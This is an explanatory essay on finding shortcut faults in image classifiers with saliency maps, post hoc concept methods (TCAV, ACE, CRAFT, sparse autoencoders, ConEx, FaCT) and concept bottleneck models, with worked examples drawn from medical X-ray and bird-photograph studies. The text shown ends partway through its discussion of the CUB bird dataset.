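# Concept-based explanations and concept bottleneck models for debugging vision models

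## Faults in image classifiers and two ways to explain them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a breed of dog or the presence of a disease. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples. They store what they learn as millions of numbers, which nobody can read as reasons for a prediction. Several families of methods try to explain these predictions. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how much each pixel of an image mattered to a prediction. Concept-based explanations describe the prediction through properties that people can recognise, such as "striped chest" or "hospital tag". A concept bottleneck model first predicts such properties from the image, then predicts the class from them alone. Engineers use these methods mostly for debugging, which means finding and fixing a model's faults.

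### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network's layers process these in turn, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, a layer's activations form a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where one learned pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while the last convolutional layers respond to larger things such as parts of objects. The final layer outputs one score per class, a step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

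*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) splits the network f at a chosen layer and writes it as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g maps the image x to its activations at that layer and h maps those activations to the scores. A saliency map relates the scores to the pixels of x, while a concept-based explanation relates them to patterns in g(x).

Training pushes the network to use whatever features predict the labels, whether or not a doctor would accept them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. Such a tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Only someone who knows the field can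 judge whether a feature lacks that connection.

The engineer is invented, but real classifiers have the same problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital system alone, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

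They then resampled the data to isolate the cause. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on data from those hospitals and 0.641 on data from Indiana. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network's score rose on data from the two hospitals and fell on data from Indiana.

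Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. These heatmaps do not show whether the pneumonia network used the token. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that being able to decode the hospital from a model's activations does not show that the model relies on it. Showing reliance requires manipulating the cue.

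In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the left/right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. Their classifiers' predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and moved significantly less when random patches of the same size were swapped. This is direct evidence of a shortcut. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites other cases, including classifiers for collapsed lung that do worse on patients without a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and X-ray classifiers that still perform well when the lungs are masked out.

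### Noticing, naming and repairing

*iNNspector* (2024) defines debugging deep learning models as identifying and fixing errors in their architecture, behaviour or training data. This covers three separate tasks. Noticing a fault means deciding that the model is defective, which is enough reason to keep it out of a hospital. Naming the fault means saying what it is, such as "this network uses the tag". Repairing it means changing the model or its data so that the fault goes away. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. For example, the drop in Indiana showed that something was wrong with the pneumonia network, but was not enough by itself to identify the fault.

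In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored the three tasks separately, though with an AI agent as the debugger. The agent received vision models that might have broken when transferred to a new system, for instance because the colour channels were reversed. It had to submit a verdict on whether the model was faulty, a diagnosis and an edit to the weights. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. On one network, it missed faults that lowered accuracy by only one to three points, so it never reached the diagnosis stage. The faults were conversion errors rather than shortcuts, so these rates are little guide to how well people would find a shortcut such as a hospital tag. Repair probably depends on a correct diagnosis in that case too.

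Studies with people measure different tasks, so their results are easy to misread. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) sorts the earlier designs. In some, people see predictions with explanations and have to spot the wrong reasons and say whether they would trust the model. In others, they choose between a sound model and a faulty one, or suggest changes, which are judged by whether the model improves. All of these designs need a planted fault, a defect the experimenters build in so that they know the right answer.

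A fault in this sense is a systematic error that affects a whole kind of image. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) gives the example of a model that detects cows on grass but misses them in unusual scenes. A single wrong prediction doesn't count as a fault, since the photograph may be ambiguous or mislabeled and there may be nothing to fix.

Shortcuts are systematic faults that mostly produce correct answers on ordinary test data, so reviewing the model's mistakes may not reveal them. Testing at another hospital helps, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work there too. A shortcut can also be rare. Idahl and colleagues planted one in a classifier of film reviews by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie". Accuracy on test reviews with that word fell to 47.5%, no better than chance, but such reviews made up less than 3.3% of the data, so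 someone checking explanations at random would seldom see one.

### How saliency maps work

The original recipe comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Suppose a class score were simply a weighted sum of the pixels. The weights would then tell us directly how much each pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but for tiny changes around one particular image it behaves approximately like one. The weights of that approximation are the gradient: for every pixel, how fast the class score changes as the pixel's value changes. One backward pass through the network computes them all. A colour pixel has three such values, so the method takes the largest in absolute size:

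M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

where S is the score of the class before softmax and I is the image. The output is a grid as large as the image with one number per pixel, which software displays as bright and dark spots.

Such maps tend to be noisy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Their method, Grad-CAM, goes as follows:

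1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every feature map.
2. Average these gradients within each map. This gives one weight per map, which expresses how strongly that learned pattern pushes the class score up or down.
3. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero, so that only places with evidence for the class remain.

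Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG-16 network in the original experiments, which users enlarge and lay over the picture. The heatmap shows less detail than earlier pixel-level maps, but it can separate classes better. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, some of the earlier methods produced nearly the same map for both classes, whereas Grad-CAM's map for "cat" left out the dog.

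Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to debug a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. The classifier did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and a count of the training pictures showed why: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. So a heatmap can help identify and fix a fault. However, the people who designed the method ran this demonstration themselves, and nobody tried to find the same fault without the maps.

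### "Where" and "what"

The standard criticism of saliency maps is that they show which regions of an image a model uses but not which features it detects there. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two maps for one photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a subtler example. A heatmap for a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, marks the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour, shape or both mattered. Maps for other birds also almost always mark the head or upper body.

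In a well-known example from Fel and colleagues, ResNet50, a widely used type of network, classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks the regions that mattered but doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT, their method for extracting concepts from a trained network, found two patterns that drove the decision. One was dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the other was ski pants, which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers. These patterns make the error understandable and let one guess which other pictures would trigger it. This is still a guess because people chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" after looking at example images.

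I would not push the complaint too far.

A heatmap that shows only where a classifier looks can still reveal the fault when the shortcut is a separate object. The saliency maps of DeGrave and colleagues frequently highlighted the left/right markers, which a viewer can recognise without further help. Heatmaps are least useful when the fault lies in a property of a region, such as its colour or texture, or is spread over the whole picture, because highlighting nearly everything gives the viewer little to go on. In the network Zech and colleagues used to identify hospitals, on average about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

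### Concepts, named and discovered

A concept is a property of an image that a person can recognise and usually name. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds that researchers have used: whole scenes ("sunny"), image qualities such as contrast, objects, parts of objects ("beak"), materials, textures and colours. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a function that assigns each image a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between expressing degrees. Because this definition refers only to images, whether a particular network encodes a concept and whether it uses that concept each need separate evidence.

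Concepts must be properties that people recognise, which also limits the faults that concept-based explanations can describe. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) reviews work in which networks exploit cues in medical images that are not obvious to humans. Such cues may have no names that an explanation could use.

Concepts enter an explanation in one of two ways. In the first, people name a concept in advance, collect images that show it and images that do not, and check whether the network's activations separate the two sets. The concepts have clear meanings, but labelling the images takes work, and people can only test for concepts they already suspect, so an engineer who has never thought of hospital tags will not collect images of them.

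Alternatively, an algorithm can discover concepts by searching the activations for recurring patterns. This is attractive for debugging because it needs no prior suspicion. But the patterns have no names, so a person has to look at the images in which a pattern is strongest and work out what they share. Lee and colleagues note that some patterns may make no sense to anyone. Even when one viewer can name a pattern, another might have chosen a different name. Achtibat and colleagues say they labelled two of the woodpecker's concepts "red spot" and "black eyes" from their own subjective understanding of the examples.

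### Explaining a finished model or building one around concepts

A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. Saliency maps and CRAFT are both post hoc. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. Rudin objects that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Anyone debugging with it has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation.

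Models built around concepts are meant to avoid this. In a concept bottleneck model, the final step receives only the concept values, so the prediction depends on them alone. But the value labelled "striped chest" may not measure striped chests, or may measure other things too, and much of the dispute over these models is about whether the values match their labels. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, count the need for concept labels in the training data among the models' main limitations, although newer variants draw the concepts from language models or other outside sources. Concept bottleneck models also don't help someone who has to judge an existing network. The engineer with the knee X-rays can reject her network or ask for a replacement, but she needs post hoc methods to examine it.

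*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) argues that weights on individual pixels are at the wrong level of abstraction, because people often reason by grouping similar examples into concepts. If that is right, people who debug a classifier with concepts should find errors that people who use heatmaps miss. Examples like the astronaut cannot establish this, because everybody knew from the start that the prediction was wrong. The harder test is the engineer's situation, in which the network's answers look fine and nobody has told her that there is a tag to look for.

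## How concepts are found in a trained classifier

Post hoc concept methods start from the activations at one layer of a trained network. For a single image, these are a list of numbers that define a point in a space with one dimension per number. Images that share a property, such as stripes, often lie in the same direction in that space. The methods search for such directions by running a set of images, called a probe dataset, through the network. Most of them then estimate how much each direction affects a class score.

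### Testing a concept with TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which most of the other methods here extend or try to replace. TCAV can test, for example, whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes.

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 images from a search engine.
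2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations g(x) at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The result is a flat boundary with the striped images mostly on one side.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.
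5. For each zebra image, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction v.
6. Count the share of zebra images for which the score rises.

Step 5 is a directional derivative. With h_k for the part of the network that turns activations into the score of class k, it reads

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_k(g(x) + εv) − h_k(g(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v

and the TCAV score from step 6 is

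TCAV = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k).

A saliency map takes the same kind of derivative with respect to individual pixels of one image, while TCAV produces one number per concept for a whole class.

In a made-up example, a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Two striped images lie at (8, 4) and (5, 8), and two random images at (4, 1) and (1, 5). The quantity 4a₁ + 3a₂ equals 44 for both striped images and 19 for both random ones, so the line 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 31.5 separates them with the widest possible margin. The vector (4, 3) is perpendicular to this line, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.8, 0.6). The example also includes four zebra photographs. The network is not linear, so the gradient of the zebra score differs from one photograph to the next.

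| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the values, so a concept that slightly raises the class score of every zebra image gets a 1. A high TCAV score therefore means the concept has a consistent effect, but not necessarily a large one.

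The score of 0.75 could also be due to chance. Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both sets are random. If such a meaningless CAV were (0, 1), the four derivatives would be −1, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the score would again be 0.75. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5, the expected score for a direction unrelated to the class. A CAV that passes this test can still represent something other than its label.

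One way to check the label is to sort other images by how closely their activations align with the CAV. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, and the top three were pinstripes. They suggest that this sorting can also reveal biases in the images chosen to represent a concept.

In two widely used networks, TCAV confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found that the Siberian husky concept matters for dogsleds, although a husky isn't part of a sled. To distinguish closely related concepts, the user can build a "relative" CAV by replacing the random images with images of the alternatives. For stripes, these could be dots and meshes, so that the CAV separates stripes from other textures.

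### Concepts that do not lie in one direction

A linear classifier may fail to find a concept that the network represents well. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, a straight line can separate any two classes, which is all the network needs. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

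They address this with a classifier that classifies a point by its closeness to the example images, so its boundary can curve around several clusters. The space on the concept's side of the boundary is called the concept activation region, and the new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside it. They tested this on a network that distinguishes 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual share of birds in each species that had the property, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. TCAV, for example, linked yellow wings to American crows.

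This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures whether concepts are present. The score uses only the activations, not the later layers that turn them into a prediction. The result is good evidence that curved regions detect concepts better than flat boundaries do, but it doesn't show that TCAR explains decisions better, and explaining decisions matters more for debugging.

### ACE: clustering pieces of images

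TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, proposed an algorithm called ACE that finds candidate concepts automatically. It takes images of one class and segments each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, computes the network's activations for it, and clusters segments with similar activations. It then discards segments that fit their cluster badly, treats each cluster as a concept, and computes a TCAV score using the cluster's segments as concept images.

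Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 50 images per class. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. With ACE, an engineer can find such a concept without suspecting it beforehand.

They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, even though the collages didn't preserve the object's shape.

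The clusters have no names. When 30 participants described clusters in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference could matter in debugging because the two descriptions suggest different tests.

### CRAFT: splitting activations into parts

Fel and colleagues point out two weaknesses of ACE. It puts each segment in a single cluster, although a segment may show several things, and the filler around an irregular segment can distort the activations. Their method, CRAFT, uses rectangular crops instead, which modern networks handle well because their training often includes cropped images. It takes the crops from all images that the network assigns to the class, including those assigned wrongly, because leaving out the errors could hide the faults one is looking for.

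The activations of n crops form a table A with one row per crop and one column for each of the p activations. CRAFT approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones,

A ≈ UWᵀ, with all entries of U and W at least 0,

choosing U and W so that the sum of squared differences between A and UWᵀ is as small as possible. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. W has r columns, with r much smaller than n and p. Each column is a direction in activation space, so it is a CAV that needed no labelled examples. Each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains.

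Suppose a layer has three activations, "dirt" is the direction (2, 0, 1), and "ski pants" is (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (4, 1, 3) then contains two units of dirt and one of ski pants, since 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 1, 3). No entry can be negative, so concepts never cancel each other out, which makes the sum easier to read. For a new image, the software keeps the concept directions, W, fixed and solves for the amounts.

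CRAFT next estimates how much each concept matters. It multiplies the amount of each concept i by a random number M_i between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the remaining layers and records the output Y. After many repetitions it computes the total Sobol index of each concept:

S_i = E[Var(Y | all M except M_i)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the output variance when only concept i varies, averaged over many settings of the other concepts. If the output were Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. A concept that affects the output only in combination with another also has a nonzero index. TCAV's derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change to the actual activations, and Fel and colleagues argue that it becomes noisier the further the layer is from the output. When they deleted concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with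 the TCAV ranking.

Some concepts remain hard to understand because the last layers merge different things that belong to the same class. For these, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation on an earlier layer, splitting the concept into sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people, who had to spot the odd one out among five crops of the same class. Non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with concepts and 67% with sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be due to chance. When asked whether a crop fitted the concept or the sub-concept better, both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

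Finally, CRAFT shows where a concept is in an image. It measures how the amount of one concept depends on the pixels, as an ordinary saliency method does for the class score. This amount comes from an optimisation procedure rather than a formula, so Fel and colleagues get its derivative from the conditions that the solution has to satisfy (implicit differentiation). They can then apply Grad-CAM or any other saliency method to produce a separate heatmap for each concept, called a concept attribution map. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be two parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, along with a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In a benchmark with human participants, CRAFT beat saliency maps in two of three tasks.

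### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) shows that concept extraction can be seen as dictionary learning. The dictionary is a set of directions, and the task is to write every activation vector as a weighted sum of them. Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly done this with sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that first became popular for explaining language models.

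The motivation is that a single activation in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has activations, by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder therefore usually has more features than the layer has activations, but lets only a few be active for any one input. In simplified form, it computes

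z = σ(E(a − b)) and â = Dz + b

where a is the activation vector, z contains the feature values, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offset b so that the reconstruction â is close to a while z stays mostly zero. One version adds a penalty on the size of z, and another keeps only the K largest values. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. CRAFT usually analyses one class at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn one set of features for all classes.

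*Position* (2025) argues for using these tools to discover unknown concepts. It calls a feature interpretable if the feature's values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so human concepts may or may not emerge.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on images. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to extract features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and compared those features with the labelled contents of a collection of scenes. The autoencoders matched the labels better than older techniques, including the type of clustering that ACE uses, on almost all measures. However, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that small changes in the training images can produce a very different dictionary. A user who finds a "hospital tag" feature might therefore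 not find it again after retraining the autoencoder on slightly different images. The paper proposes building each direction as a weighted average of real activations, which makes the dictionary more stable.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a stricter test. For each property labelled by people in bird photographs, they looked for up to three features that were active on the images with that property. They allowed several because autoencoders often split a concept, so "striped belly" may become one feature for stripes and another for the belly. They then used an image generator to change one property at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off.

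Linear classifiers trained on the labels, similar to those used in TCAV, matched the labels far better than any of the autoencoders did. So a network can contain information about a property even when the autoencoder has no clear feature for it. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edited images, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

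A dictionary may have thousands of features, too many for a person to name one by one. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 receives the 25 training images that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label for what they share. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, went on to measure how good such automatic names are:

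1. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 patches and let a model write a caption for every patch.
2. Give a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a feature, together with the feature's value on each patch, and ask what concept the feature represents.
3. Give it the captions from five more such images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the values from the name alone.
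4. Correlate the predictions with the true values.

A perfect name would score 1. Over 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one set-up, shuffling the captions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the names carry information. But many names were generic, and the captions may have left out details that the feature depends on. A low score can therefore mean an unclear feature or a poor description of a clear one. In a small survey on two features, "branches" and "water", the language model predicted the values better than the average participant.

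A feature with a fitting name may still be irrelevant to the prediction. The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, so it learns patterns whether or not the later layers use them. Debugging a classifier still requires measuring the feature's effect on the class score, for instance by removing the feature and running the remaining layers.

### Showing the concept and its place together

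Recent methods such as *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combine named concepts with heatmaps. *ConEx* first uses the language model GPT-4o to list visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and then uses a segmentation model to mark them in the images. It keeps attributes that occur in at least 15% of the class's images and whose regions cover enough of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts. Each concept's activation vector (CAV) is the average activation of 100 segments that show the concept minus the average activation of 100 segments that show other concepts.

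For a new image, ConEx computes one map showing where the concept is present and another showing where the activations contributed to the class score, then multiplies them. A region is highlighted only if both values are high. ConEx then blanks out the concept's regions and weights the concept's map by the relative drop in the class probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. The full heatmaps currently work only for convolutional networks.

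Elisha and colleagues checked the combined maps by revealing an image's pixels from most to least important and tracking the class probability. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1, against 58.0 for the best pixel-based method, so adding concept names did not make the map worse. In a survey, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept and picked the matching explanation from five. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, which is much easier than finding a fault.

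*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) changes the network itself. It starts from a B-cos network, whose output for any given image is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the image. It inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. The concepts' contributions then add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's value. In one image of a school bus, a "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the score. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than three percentage points compared with the same network without the autoencoder.

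FaCT includes an example of a basketball photograph that the model classified as volleyball. Ordinary heatmaps for the two classes didn't explain the confusion. FaCT showed that four concepts supported both classes: a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt, and limbs. An automatic naming tool labelled the first two "balls" and "jerseys", but called the person in a shirt "rugby" and the limbs "flexible". The last two labels would have puzzled a user who saw only the names, even though each concept's contribution was calculated exactly.

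### What the user has to supply

| Method | What the user supplies | Who or what proposes the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, concept activation regions | The network, a hypothesis, images with and without the concept | The user |
| ACE | The network, images of the class | Clustering |
| CRAFT | The network, images that it assigns to the class | Matrix factorisation |
| Sparse autoencoder | The network, a large set of unlabelled images | The autoencoder, with names from a person or a language model |
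| ConEx | The network, images with class labels | A language model |
| FaCT | A B-cos network, a large set of unlabelled images | The autoencoder built into the model |

TCAV becomes useful to the engineer only once she suspects the tag. It can then test that suspicion with a few dozen images.

ConEx also depends on a prior idea of what belongs to the class, even though it looks automatic. A language model asked to describe an arthritic knee would probably list narrowed joints and bone spurs, not a tag in the corner of the image. The filter then favours concepts that cover the object itself. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that such concepts can keep background artefacts out of explanations. For debugging, this is a serious drawback because the network may be relying on those artefacts.

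ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders give the engineer a better chance of finding the tag because they take candidates from the activations, whatever those contain. They still need probe images that include the tag, and they work best when it is common. ACE removes segments that are too rare to form a cluster, and CRAFT has only r directions for a whole class. Either could easily miss a shortcut as rare as the one that Idahl and colleagues planted. A large sparse autoencoder has more features available for rare patterns, but the engineer then has to find the right one among thousands, some with vague names. Ranking them by their effect on the class score shortens the list, but she still has to recognise the tag as a fault.

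## How concept bottleneck models are built and trained

In a concept bottleneck model, the concept encoder g turns the image x into k numbers, one per concept, and the label predictor f turns those numbers into a label:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)).

Hats mark predictions, while c and y stand for the true concepts and label. Each output of g is now a named concept, unlike in the earlier formulas, where g stood for the lower layers of an ordinary network and its activations had no assigned meaning. Because f receives only ĉ, two images with the same predicted concept values always get the same predicted label.

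*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these models their standard form, but the idea is older. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues built systems that recognised faces by first predicting attributes, and Lampert and colleagues did the same for animals. Neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon outperformed such systems. Attributes stayed popular mainly for tasks with few training examples, where a system can apply what it has learned about old classes to new ones.

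Almost any network can become a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to hold one number per concept and add a penalty for wrong concept values. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in the images the model classifies later.

A concept bottleneck model must predict the label from the concepts alone. Some networks instead predict concepts and labels side by side from shared layers. Such a network may predict both "bone spur" and "severe arthritis", but changing the "bone spur" value has no effect on the arthritis grade. Other networks give the label predictor both the concepts and other information from the image. Changing "bone spur" then affects the grade, but the other information may still reflect the spur.

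### Three training schemes

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A concept bottleneck model uses two kinds of loss. L_Y compares the predicted label with the true one, and L_C does the same for a single concept. Here xᵢ is training image i, yᵢ is its label, and cᵢⱼ is its label for concept j. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes.

Independent training fits the two halves separately:

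g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

The label predictor learns from the true concepts, although it will later receive predicted ones.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f to its output:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

If the encoder often misses striped chests, a label predictor trained on its output learns to give that concept little weight, whereas one trained independently on the true concept values relies on the concept as if the encoder were always right. Independent training works better when a person supplies the true values, because the label predictor was trained on them.

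Joint training fits both halves at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts compared with a label error. If a change to the encoder lowers the label loss by 0.05 but raises the summed concept loss by 1, the total loss falls by 0.04 when λ = 0.01 and rises by 0.95 when λ = 1, so training favours the change only at the smaller weight. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer has concept names but isn't trained to match them. A very large λ approximates sequential training.

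A small λ is therefore a risk for anyone who wants to debug with the concepts, because a predicted value can stop matching the concept it is named after. How small λ can safely be depends on the task. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee X-rays and 0.01 for birds. When they tried 0.01 on the X-rays, the predicted concepts drifted so far from their intended meanings that replacing them with the radiologists' values made the predictions slightly worse.

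The label predictor for birds was a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concepts. For knees, it was a small three-layer network, whose weights are much harder to interpret. The concept encoder was a large image network in both cases. A concept bottleneck model therefore shows how the label depends on the concepts, but not how the concepts are computed from the pixels.

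### Bird photographs and knee X-rays

Most research on these models uses Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Online workers without expertise in birds labelled the attributes, one worker per annotation, and they sometimes disagreed. For the same species, some marked the belly as red and others as "rufous" (reddish-brown).

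Koh and colleagues removed this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species have. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, count 28 underlying properties among these, since a single property such as wing colour accounts for several yes-or-no concepts.

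The vote gives all birds of a species the same 112 concept values, so the concept labels contain no information beyond the species name. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch is still labelled "black wings", and a young or female bird that looks different from most of its species still gets the species' labels. CUB records which parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues did not use these records in training. The encoder therefore has to predict features that the photograph does not show, which it can do only from the rest of the picture, for instance by recognising the species. High concept accuracy on CUB is thus weak evidence that the predicted value for "black wings" depends on the wings.

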